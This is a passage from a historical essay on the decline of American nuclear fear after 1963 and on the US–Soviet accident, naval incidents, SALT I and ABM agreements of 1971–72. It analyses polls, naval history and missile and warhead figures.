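Boyer first rejects two popular explanations for the decline in public concern after 1963. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face, which he called "psychic numbing". Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and the arms industry. Boyer objects that both conditions existed before 1963 as well as after, so they can't explain why concern fell when it did. The objection is sound, but it also applies to at least one of his own five explanations.

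He suggests that Americans thought the risk had fallen, partly because the treaties gave an appearance of progress. Gallup's figures for April 1963 support his claim about the risk but not his claim about the treaties. The test ban did not make the public noticeably more hopeful about the Soviet Union. The share who thought a peaceful settlement with Russia was possible fell from 61% in December 1962 to 48% in June 1963, and to 44% in a poll that began ten days after the signing. Expectation of war later rose again, but the movement did not revive. By June 1965, 34% expected a world war within five years, and in March 1966, 21% expected one within a year, four times the share in 1963.

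The loss of immediacy fits the dates better. Fallout had given people a reason to worry about nuclear weapons even without a war, because radioactive strontium was turning up in wheat and milk. After 1963 the superpowers tested underground, which left no mushroom clouds to film. Novels and films about nuclear war became much rarer. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri found that students opposed nuclear war more strongly immediately after watching a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Boyer wonders how long the effect lasted. But a mass movement does not need visible fallout, since a larger one grew in the early 1980s, when nobody was testing in the atmosphere.

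Boyer also thinks that enthusiasm for nuclear power made the atom less frightening. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, promised cheap power, medical wonders and abundant food. This is the weakest of the five explanations. The power programme gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, after the Student Peace Union had disbanded. Boyer's evidence also consists of speeches and magazine articles, which don't show how the people who heard or read them felt.

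Boyer's argument that nuclear strategy reassured the public has a similar problem with dates. Strategists held that neither side would attack if each could still destroy the other after being hit first. McNamara gave this idea wide publicity in 1967, four years after public fear began to decline. Boyer also says that strategy had become so technical that ordinary people were only dimly aware of it, which makes it hard to see how the details could have reassured them. They may have been reassured by a simpler belief that nobody would be mad enough to start a nuclear war.

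Vietnam clearly replaced disarmament as the movement's main cause. Donald Keys, SANE's executive director, wrote that the group would much rather work on disarmament, "But is there any choice?" Yet the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the major American escalation of February 1965. Public attention had already shifted by 1964, when Americans told Gallup that race was the country's most important problem. Some activists did turn to Vietnam early. A student disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin dropped the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam.

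Boyer adds that the young radicals of the New Left had their own reasons to leave the antinuclear movement. SANE had alienated many students in 1960 by excluding communists after a senator accused it of harbouring them. Students for a Democratic Society, the main radical campus group, assumed in a 1963 manifesto that officials in Washington were rational enough to avoid nuclear war, and concentrated on poverty and American intervention abroad.

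Vietnam therefore better explains why the movement did not recover in the late 1960s than why it first declined. It does not explain the lack of public attention in the mid-1970s. The war ended in 1975, and a year later the magazine editor Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, was still complaining that hardly anyone talked about nuclear stockpiles. Détente is a more likely reason by then, as Peace Magazine also suggests.

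### What the leaders feared

Some leaders were much more frightened in October 1962 than most of the public. In Illinois, only about 4% of people had done anything for their safety or survival because of the crisis. Smith quotes McNamara as recalling, "I thought I might never see another Saturday night". Anatoly Gribkov, the Soviet army's chief of operations, remembered catastrophe "hanging by a thread". Smith takes both quotations from 1990s publications, so hindsight may have made them more dramatic. But on the day the crisis ended, Kennedy had already written of events becoming unmanageable. The leaders knew more than the public about what had gone wrong, including the U-2 that strayed over Soviet territory.

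Leaders' concern also lasted longer than the public's. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Kosygin warned Johnson over the hotline of a possible "grave catastrophe". That September McNamara spoke publicly of the "mad momentum" of the arms race. Three months earlier Jerome Wiesner, formerly Kennedy's science adviser, had observed that the public seemed to have little concern about missile defences, then a major issue among specialists. These remarks show that leaders could take the danger seriously when voters were thinking about something else, though they don't show how afraid the men were.

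Leaders also tried to manage public fear. The film *On the Beach* shows survivors of a nuclear war waiting in Australia for the fallout to kill them. Cabinet minutes from December 1959 record Leo Hoegh, Eisenhower's civil defence director, calling it "very harmful" because it left viewers without hope. The State Department and the US Information Agency worried that it might lead audiences to favour "radical solutions" instead of disarmament with safeguards. Kennedy, by contrast, increased public alarm during the 1961 Berlin crisis by urging Americans to prepare shelters. His administration printed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. Government policy therefore caused some of the fear in that September's Gallup poll, which makes it harder to treat public fear as an independent cause of what governments did next.

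### Fear and the dates of agreements

The table lists the polls alongside American and Soviet conduct. The figures for 1961 and 1963 come from Smith, the one for 1969 from Boyer, and those for 1978 and 1987 from Nehnevajsa. An economics paper, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, reports the 1983 Gallup figure. Because the questions differ, the percentages do not form a single series.

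| Poll | Result | What the two governments did |
|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | 53% expected a world war within five years | Both resumed nuclear testing that month |
| April 1963 | 24% expected a world war within five years | Signed the hotline agreement in June and the test ban in August |
| 1969 | 2% named nuclear war among the main national problems | Signed agreements on accidents in 1971 and on missiles in 1972 |
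| 1978 | 29% thought nuclear war likely or very likely | Signed SALT II in June 1979 |
| End of 1983 | 52% put the chance of world war within ten years at half or more | Agreed to improve the hotline in 1984, but signed no new limits on weapons until 1987 |
| May–June 1987 | 39% thought nuclear war likely or very likely | Signed a treaty in December abolishing their intermediate-range missiles |

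Widespread public fear was evidently not necessary for an agreement, since the two powers signed their first limits on missiles when Americans were hardly thinking about nuclear war. By 1971 Americans were more troubled by conditions at home. TIME's *A Different Fourth* reported that nearly half thought national tensions could lead to "a real breakdown in this country". Fear was also not sufficient for an agreement, since it was high in September 1961, when the testing moratorium broke down, and again in 1983, almost four years after détente ended.

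Americans had grown pessimistic about world affairs again just before détente ended. In a Gallup poll that finished on 3 December 1979, 80% expected 1980 to be a year of international discord, up from 53% a year earlier. Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran at the time, but Soviet troops had not yet invaded Afghanistan. Peace Magazine traces the antinuclear revival to the late 1970s, when contamination from nuclear power plants renewed old fears and the end of the Vietnam War had freed activists to return to the subject.

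The new movement's central demand was a "freeze", in which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg wrote the movement's founding statement in 1980. Years earlier, she had learned that talks on a comprehensive test ban broke down with Washington asking for seven inspections a year and Moscow offering three, and she had wondered why they did not compromise on five.

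Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and reported that 77% of Americans supported a mutual nuclear freeze, with little difference by age, sex or income. The share who thought their chances of surviving a nuclear war were poor rose from 52% in a Gallup poll some months after the missile crisis to about 70% by the early 1980s. Yet Fiske found that most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it, not even signing a petition. The freeze movement was the largest peace movement in American history, but only a minority of Americans took part.

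The freeze campaign may have contributed to the 1987 treaty. President Ronald Reagan's White House took it seriously enough to try both to defeat it and to co-opt it. But the treaty came four years after the 1983 poll, and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime. The dates cannot show how much the campaign and Gorbachev each mattered. Any claim that fear leads to agreements after a delay has the same problem. The test ban came nine months after the missile crisis, and the first missile limits came almost ten years after it. If both delays count as evidence, nearly any Cold War agreement could be attributed to an earlier scare.

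Public fear could also work against restraint. Boyer notes that opposition to nuclear testing weakened when relations with Moscow were tense and grew when they improved. In late 1959, a fairly calm period, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the testing moratorium. People who feared fallout had reason to want fewer tests, but those who feared a Soviet attack might want more weapons. Answers to a question about the likelihood of world war do not show which of these fears people held.

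Public opinion may have helped arms control even when people were not very frightened. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 polls with government decisions on four arms control efforts, including the test ban, SALT I and SALT II. He concluded that public support of 60% or more influences policy even against powerful opponents within the government. But he also found that attitudes to arms control were fairly stable, and that the public was only about half as aware of negotiations and agreements as of the weapons themselves. Steady approval can make an agreement safer for a president to sign, but it does not explain why he signs it when he does. The main reasons for the agreements of 1971 and 1972 must lie in what the American and Soviet governments and their armed forces wanted.

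## Rules against accidents and collisions at sea, 1971 and 1972

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what to tell each other if something went wrong with a nuclear weapon. In May 1972 they agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea. Neither agreement required either side to give up any weapons, and neither attracted much attention. Both were meant to keep accidents like those of 27 October 1962 from leading to war.

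### The Accidents Measures Agreement

The agreement on nuclear accidents was a by-product of SALT, the talks on limiting missiles. Early in the talks the delegates found that both sides were worried about accidental war, and they set up two working groups, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. One group dealt with improving the hotline. The other worked out what each government should do about a nuclear incident:

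- maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary";
- notify the other side at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and try to disarm or destroy the weapon if it is its own;
- notify the other side at once if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with those systems;
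- give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

Urgent messages were to go mainly by hotline. The agreement took effect on the day of signing, 30 September 1971, and has no end date.

Each government must report incidents and warnings only if it judges that they could create a risk of nuclear war, and the other side has no way to check. A government would therefore have to admit a frightening mistake to its rival when doing so was most embarrassing. It is unclear whether either government has ever done so. The agreement would also have been of limited help in 1962, when a U-2 strayed over Soviet territory, since the plane carried no nuclear weapon.

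The rule on launches is the most practical because the other side can see a missile coming and knows whether anyone announced it. But it covered only some launches. In 1988 the two governments signed a separate agreement to notify each other of intercontinental and submarine-launched missile launches (Russian Life, *ICBM Launch Agreement*, 2009). Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, presumably meant these rules when he said in June 2026 that launch arrangements remained in place.

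### Collisions in the 1960s

American and Soviet forces met far more often at sea than on land. In the 1950s the worst encounters were in the air, where American planes flew along Soviet borders, and sometimes across them, to locate radars. More than a hundred airmen died, according to *Incidents at Sea* (McKinney, 2019), a review of David Winkler's standard history. After an American submarine fired a ballistic missile underwater in July 1960, the Soviet Union began to give its navy higher priority. It sent out spy ships disguised as trawlers, which followed American carriers and got in their way. The spy ships were unarmed, so a collision was unlikely to turn into a battle. Later in the 1960s Soviet warships joined in.

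Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes two of the worst incidents. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker*, which was trying to stop them from disrupting flights from the carrier *Hornet*. Pedrozo dates this to May 1968, but it seems to have happened a year earlier. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

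The United States had already proposed talks that March, so the crash cannot have prompted the proposal. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. McKinney thinks it accepted because it feared its own young, inexperienced officers might cause a showdown.

The missile crisis had little direct part in these rules, and it may have added to the incidents at sea they addressed. According to the historian Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler traces the incidents partly to the Soviet naval buildup after the crisis and partly to the Vietnam War, which brought the U.S. and Soviet fleets closer together.

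### What the navies agreed

Naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. William D. Smith, in *Incidents-at-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical discussion away from the political limelight. But Nixon's coming visit to Moscow also gave the negotiators a deadline. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The agreement was one of nearly a dozen at the summit, and the limits on missiles got most of the attention.

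The main rules, as Pedrozo and the Federation of American Scientists summarise them, answered particular kinds of harassment.

| Practice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Bumping and near misses | Ships follow the international rules of the road and stay well clear of each other |
| Spying from close by | Surveillance ships keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision, and do not embarrass or endanger the ships they watch |
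| Disrupting formations and carriers | Ships do not hinder a formation's manoeuvres, or a ship that is launching aircraft or taking on supplies |
| Mock attacks | Ships and aircraft do not simulate attacks, and ships do not launch objects towards passing ships |
| Searchlights | Ships do not light up the other side's bridge |
| Low passes | Pilots approach with great caution and do not perform aerobatics over ships |

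Ships also had to show their intentions with internationally recognised signals, and each side had to announce dangerous activities, normally three to five days in advance.

Some of these rules would have covered the searchlights and low-flying aircraft that Captain Savitsky saw when his submarine, B-59, surfaced in October 1962. They would have done less to limit the hunt that forced him to surface. The agreement requires ships exercising with submerged submarines to show a signal, but it has no rules for encounters between submarines. According to Smith, the United States insisted on leaving such rules out.

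The Soviet side wanted the agreement to set numerical limits on how close ships and aircraft could come. The US Navy refused, preferring general rules of conduct, and the Soviet negotiators gave way on the understanding that they could raise the matter again. Russian officials were still doing so in 2017. Moss thinks the request is reasonable. American commanders must defend their ships against hostile intent, and it is hard to judge how close a fast, low pass must come before it counts as hostile. Radar and satellite navigation have made distances easy to measure, and neither side now needs to come so close to watch the other.

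The navies dealt with incidents through their attachés, the naval officers at each embassy, instead of through diplomats. They also met once a year to review them, taking turns as host. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in Washington in May 1973, told his officers to stay away from secrets and to be "absolutely, completely honest". According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), an airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel, for reasons he never understood, replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. The meeting led to a protocol that also banned mock attacks on merchant ships.

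### Did serious incidents become rarer?

Most accounts agree that dangerous encounters declined after 1972, but the numbers are poor. Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, but his only source is a 2009 article by a retired American admiral. According to Bogart's (2018) review, Winkler's book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents since then. At 100 a year, incidents would have passed Winkler's total for 1945 to 1972 in less than three years, so the two counts must measure different things.

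Winkler's figures average about nine encounters a year before the agreement and seven a year from 1972 to 2016. This comparison is also unfair because the later figure includes Chinese ships, and the agreement created a procedure for reporting incidents, which probably made the later records more complete.

Officials who saw the reports were more confident. John Lehman, President Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. But nearly all the testimony is American. McKinney complains that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, so it is hard to know how often Soviet officers thought the Americans were at fault. The departure of American forces from Vietnam in 1973 may also explain some of the decline.

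The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 is better evidence than the totals. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support their allies. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between the two navies and partly credits the agreement. A single war can't prove that the rules worked, but a collision would have been most dangerous in a situation like this.

### The meetings after Afghanistan

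The May 1980 review was due in Moscow less than five months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. That April the *Harlan County*, an American ship watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, reported a series of violations by Soviet ships and aircraft. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the meeting, and Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley recommended that the Pentagon let him delay it by ninety days. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow might then claim that Washington had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. He also pointed out that the review was the proper place to complain about violations, and the delegation went to Moscow.

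*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts how the Americans cut back on hospitality. They declined lavish social events outside the capital. The Soviet officers were rather hurt and kept saying that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks stayed cordial through 1983.

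The agreement faced a harder test after 1 September 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement, and Foley, by then commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, the Soviet delegates made a special effort to restore confidence.

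A year later there was another dispute about the social events. Caspar Weinberger, the US Secretary of Defense, had them removed from the 1985 programme in Washington, and the Soviet side pulled out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*. The withdrawal is slightly surprising, because Soviet officers had put up with plainer hospitality since 1980. Perhaps a meeting with no hospitality at all looked like an insult.

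### The agreement in 2026

Russia took over the Soviet side of the agreement, and the two navies kept meeting to review it, sometimes after gaps of several years. They met in the summers of 2016 and 2017, although Congress had restricted military cooperation with Russia after its intervention in Ukraine in 2014. They met again in Moscow on 25 July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). It is unclear whether they have held a review since Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A U.S. Naval Institute article described the agreement as still in place in December 2023, and there has been no sign since that either government has ended it.

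Russian pilots have not always followed the agreement. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew past the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, once at an estimated distance of 30 feet, according to Stars and Stripes (2016). In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea. The agreement appears to be in force, and the two navies have observed it imperfectly, but there is little evidence that they still meet under it.

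The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* counts twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with the Soviet Union. Denmark was not among them. In October 2026 it turned down a Russian proposal for one, *Vedomosti* reported, so Moscow evidently still wants them.

### Why it survived

The agreement may have lasted because naval officers ran it and had good reasons to keep it. Winkler considers the attaché channel and the annual reviews essential to its durability. The navies also kept the details of their talks private, which made it easier to admit fault. Edward Melanson, an American captain who took part in the talks, thought the Soviet Navy also valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

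The events of 1980 fit this explanation badly. American admirals themselves considered a delay, and a lawyer talked the Pentagon out of it. In 1985 a political decision about dinners stopped the meeting. Low visibility seems to have helped in ordinary times, but it did not prevent politicians from disrupting the reviews.

Good procedures were not enough to prevent incidents. In 1998 the United States and China signed a maritime agreement that borrowed much from the 1972 one, including annual private consultations. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane, and in 2009 Chinese vessels forced an American surveillance ship to make an emergency stop. Pedrozo argues that Washington and Moscow both wanted their fleets to go where they liked, while Beijing objects to foreign military surveillance off its coast. Many of the Chinese vessels involved were civilian, so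 rules between navies would not have covered them.

The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues that the 1972 agreement lasted because both governments reduced incidents only in ways that suited their other strategic aims, and that it "merely changed the form of confrontation". The agreement's omissions support this argument. The United States kept its submarines out of the rules and rejected fixed distances, and both sides could go on spying. But each navy did make small concessions. Lehman said in 1983 that Soviet crews had stopped certain kinds of harassment after American complaints, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. Limits on how crews behaved could prevent collisions without making the two navies any less hostile.

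The agreement covered only the high seas, so it did not apply when the two governments put a dispute over territorial waters ahead of avoiding collisions. Early in 1988 the United States sent two warships through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships rammed both. At that summer's review of the agreement, a Soviet admiral called such voyages needlessly provocative. Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American side, agreed and recommended backing off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, the Soviet Union recognised the right of passage, and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right off Crimea.

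## The 1972 limits on missiles and missile defences

On 26 May 1972, the day after the two navies' agreement, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two documents that made up SALT I, which limited nuclear forces directly. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles and had no end date.

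In October 1962 the United States was far ahead, so the Soviet Union would have gained little from a freeze. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Many writers trace this build-up to the Soviet humiliation over Cuba. If they are right, the crisis contributed to the arms race as well as to the efforts to control it.

### The Soviet build-up

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) can fly from one superpower's territory to the other's. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Norris (2012) counts 42 Soviet ICBMs during the crisis, against an American peak of 182. The figures for 1972 come from the State Department's letter submitting the two agreements to Nixon (State Department 1972).

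| | United States, 1962 | Soviet Union, 1962 | United States, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 182 | 42 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles | 112 | 0 | 656 | 740 |

The figures for the two years are not perfectly comparable, because the American figures for 1962 cover missiles ready to fire, while those for 1972 cover launchers, including Soviet ones still under construction. An American estimate from the time of the crisis also lists 97 Soviet submarine missiles, but Norris does not count them among the weapons that could reach the United States. Counting bombs as well as missiles, he estimates that the United States could have used about 3,500 strategic warheads in 1962 and the Soviet Union about 300.

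*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which draws on Soviet documents, gives a lower figure of 1,293 Soviet ICBMs for 1972. This is probably compatible with the American figure, because Podvig leaves out the oldest types and the American figure includes unfinished silos.

The United States stopped adding launchers in the 1960s. McNamara told a magazine in April 1965 that the Soviet leaders had "decided that they have lost the quantitative race", but five years later the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

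### Kuznetsov's warning

Writers who blame Cuba for the build-up often quote Vasily Kuznetsov, who negotiated with John McCloy in New York after the crisis. According to Commentary's 1982 essay *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later*, he told McCloy during the talks on removing Soviet bombers from Cuba, "You Americans will never be able to do this to us again!" The essay gives no source. The Moscow Times' *Close Shots* words the remark differently and attributes it to an unnamed colleague of Khrushchev. If the remark is genuine, the story presumably started with McCloy and has been retold loosely since.

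Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, also recalled Kuznetsov declaring that Moscow would "never tolerate such humiliation" again, in memoir extracts that Time published as *Breaking with Moscow*. He seems to be describing a conversation among Soviet officials. But his memoir came out in 1985, when the McCloy story was already in print and could have influenced his memory. Kuznetsov was also a diplomat and did not decide how many missiles the Soviet Union built.

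Shevchenko is more useful on the armed forces. He says that before the crisis they wanted long-term programmes to match the United States and had no interest in a quick fix in Cuba. Khrushchev resisted because he wanted the money for consumer goods. After the crisis the military won the argument, and anyone who objected to the expense was likely to hear, "Remember Cuba?"

In an article also called *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Kahan and Long (1972) describe the same dilemma using American sources. Kennedy had tripled the rate at which the United States built Polaris missile submarines and doubled its capacity to make Minuteman ICBMs. He kept this programme even after his officials established that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. Kahan and Long argue that by mid-1962 Moscow had strong military and political reasons to catch up, and that putting medium-range missiles in Cuba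 was a cheap way to start.

The dates of the missile programmes suggest that the Soviet wish for equality came before the Cuban crisis, but most of the newer Soviet ICBMs came from a programme that the government approved afterwards. It approved development of the R-36, a heavy ICBM, in April 1962, six months before the crisis, and of the lighter UR-100 in March 1963, five months after it. By 1970, on Podvig's figures, 982 of the 1,254 newer ICBMs were UR-100s.

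The crisis probably helped the Soviet armed forces secure more funding. It is less likely that the Soviet Union would have stayed far behind the United States without the crisis, since the American force was growing quickly and Khrushchev lost power in 1964.

### Why near-equality made limits possible

A freeze at October 1962 levels would have preserved an American lead of more than four to one in ICBMs. In January 1964, President Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles, but Moscow refused. By the time SALT began in November 1969, the Soviet Union could agree to a freeze without accepting inferiority. Washington also had more to gain from a freeze than before, because the Soviet Union was still building silos and the United States had no plans to add any.

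Near-equality in nuclear forces made bargaining easier, but it may have made crises more dangerous. Norris thinks it was probably fortunate that the Cuban crisis came while both sides' forces were still immature. Later, when the two sides were roughly equal and watched each other more closely, a precaution by one could have prompted a higher alert by the other, and so on until leaders lost control.

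### The Interim Agreement

The agreement prohibited both sides from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers, although they could finish those already under construction. It also capped the number of missile launchers on submarines.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before any replacements | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
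| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The United States could exceed 656 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union 740, only by dismantling an older launcher for each new one. The United States could reach 710 by giving up 54 older ICBM launchers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The Soviet Union could add 210 in the same way. These trades left the totals unchanged at 1,710 for the United States and about 2,358 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet advantage of 648.

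The agreement was looser about the missiles themselves. Neither side could turn a silo for a light missile into one for a modern heavy missile such as the Soviet R-36, which the Americans called the SS-9. Both agreed not to enlarge their silos' dimensions by more than 10 to 15%. If a silo's depth and diameter both grew by 15%, however, its volume would grow by about half (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

The United States failed to get Soviet agreement on what counted as a heavy missile, so it announced its own definition. It also declared that deploying mobile ICBMs would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims because they would be difficult to monitor. The United States thereby signalled what it would object to, but its statements did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviets later replaced many UR-100s with the much larger UR-100N.

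### Checking from space

Both agreements relied on national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, to verify compliance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) emphasises that satellite images took the place of inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its own weapons. But both sides could continue their existing building practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep the roof.

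Satellites could check the limits, so the negotiators avoided the dispute over inspectors that had helped to defeat a comprehensive test ban. Unlike a small underground explosion, a missile silo is hard to mistake for anything natural, because it is large, takes a long time to build and stays in place. The negotiators counted launchers rather than warheads because satellites could photograph a silo but could not show how many warheads were on the missile inside.

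Photographs can be ambiguous, so the ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, which also served the Interim Agreement. A government that saw something suspicious could raise it there, and the other could volunteer information to clear it up. The Commission also worked out how each side should dismantle weapons and could consider amendments. It had no power to rule that a party had violated either agreement.

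A history of the treaty reproduced by Russian Life (2008) gives too favourable a picture of the treaty's whole life when it says that every Soviet activity Washington questioned there either stopped or turned out, after further explanation, not to be a concern. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it was a violation. Years of discussion did not resolve the dispute until the Soviet leadership changed its policy.

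### Why limit defences?

The ABM Treaty (1972) banned either side from defending its whole country against ballistic missiles. Each side could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each. The treaty also banned missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, and it restricted the large radars that a national defence would need, which take years to build.

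The treaty's preamble calls limits on missile defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The reasoning was that each side wanted to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and would build more weapons if the other's defences put this in doubt. Suppose a country wants 200 warheads to reach their targets. If its rival can stop 300, it needs 500, and it will probably build more than that because it can't know how well the defences would work in a war.

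Defences could also make it more tempting to strike first. If each side had 1,000 warheads and enough interceptors to stop 200, a side that launched everything would get 800 through, and the defences would hardly matter. But if a surprise attack had already destroyed 850 of its warheads, it would have only 150 left to retaliate with, and the interceptors could stop them all. Real interceptors were much less reliable than this, but a cautious planner could not count on the other side's interceptors to fail.

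The treaty had critics from the start. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared for the summit by Kissinger's office, predicted complaints that the treaty left the United States with a "worthless" defence of its missiles and a "useless" one for Washington, and did nothing to reduce the Soviet offensive threat. The notes also predicted the argument that the Soviet Union would benefit more from defending Moscow, because its interceptors might work against the smaller Chinese, British and French forces.

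In July 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one missile defence area each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but shut it down in 1976.

Analysts still disagree about whether the treaty slowed the offensive arms race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group, complains that supporters persuaded the Senate to approve it by promising that the Soviet Union would stop deploying ICBMs if the United States did not build defences. By Podvig's figures, the number of newer Soviet ICBMs rose from 1,293 in 1972 to 1,416 in 1976 and then stayed almost level. Some of that rise came from silos already under construction, and the Interim Agreement was the more direct reason it stopped. The critics' case is much stronger on warheads. Without the treaty, both sides might have built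 even more warheads to get past large defences, but this cannot be tested.

### 550 missiles, 1,650 warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States began deploying these missiles in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and kept them after the ABM Treaty limited those defences.

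The Interim Agreement explicitly allowed the United States to put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into existing silos. Suppose that it replaced 550 single-warhead missiles in this way:

- before: 550 launchers × 1 warhead = 550 warheads;
- after: 550 launchers × 3 warheads = 1,650 warheads.

That adds 1,100 warheads but no launchers. If the other 504 American ICBMs carried one warhead each, the whole force would have 2,154, close to Podvig's figure of about 2,200 for the mid-1970s. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article, says that by 1972 multiple warheads had already created a "warhead gap" in America's favour.

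The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974 and had larger missiles on which to put multiple warheads. Its three new types carried four, six or eight warheads. By Podvig's account, it was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, and by 1978–79 it had more than 3,000 on fewer than 500 missiles. The number of launchers hardly changed during this buildup.

In 1970 the United States proposed banning MIRVs with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet counter-proposal banned their production but not their testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up on the technology while the United States had no way to check Soviet factories. Neither government pressed very hard for a compromise, because the United States did not want to give up its lead and the Soviet Union did not want to be left permanently behind.

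MIRVs also made a surprise attack on missile silos more favourable to the attacker. An attacker that aims two warheads at each silo uses two single-warhead missiles to destroy at most one missile, but can attack five silos with one missile that carries ten warheads. In the late 1970s Americans often warned that 210 Soviet ICBMs could destroy about 90% of the American ones. If each Soviet missile carried ten warheads, there would be 2,100 warheads, or about two for every American launcher.

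This danger was real in principle, but American analysts expected it too soon. They thought the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet flight tests showed a distance of about 400 metres, a difference that matters a great deal against a hardened silo. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability American intelligence had attributed to it ten years earlier. He also finds that Soviet leaders chose multiple warheads and stronger silos in the late 1960s and early 1970s so that they could retaliate after an attack. American planners could not see those decisions, and the same missiles might have served for either a first strike or retaliation.

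### Jackson's demand and the expiry of 1977

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty in August 1972 by 88 votes to 2. The Interim Agreement met more resistance, mainly because it allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. Congress adopted the amendment that September when it approved the agreement.

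Jackson's concern about the future was reasonable, because the Soviet Union had more launchers and larger missiles and could gain a great deal once it mastered MIRVs, as it soon did. But the launcher totals left out the large American leads in long-range bombers and the American lead in warheads. The freeze also did not require the United States to give up any launchers or cancel any plans to build more. Equal totals would have been easier to defend in Congress, but they would not have solved the problem of missiles carrying different numbers of warheads. The amendment shaped the later SALT II negotiations, in which the United States sought equal ceilings.

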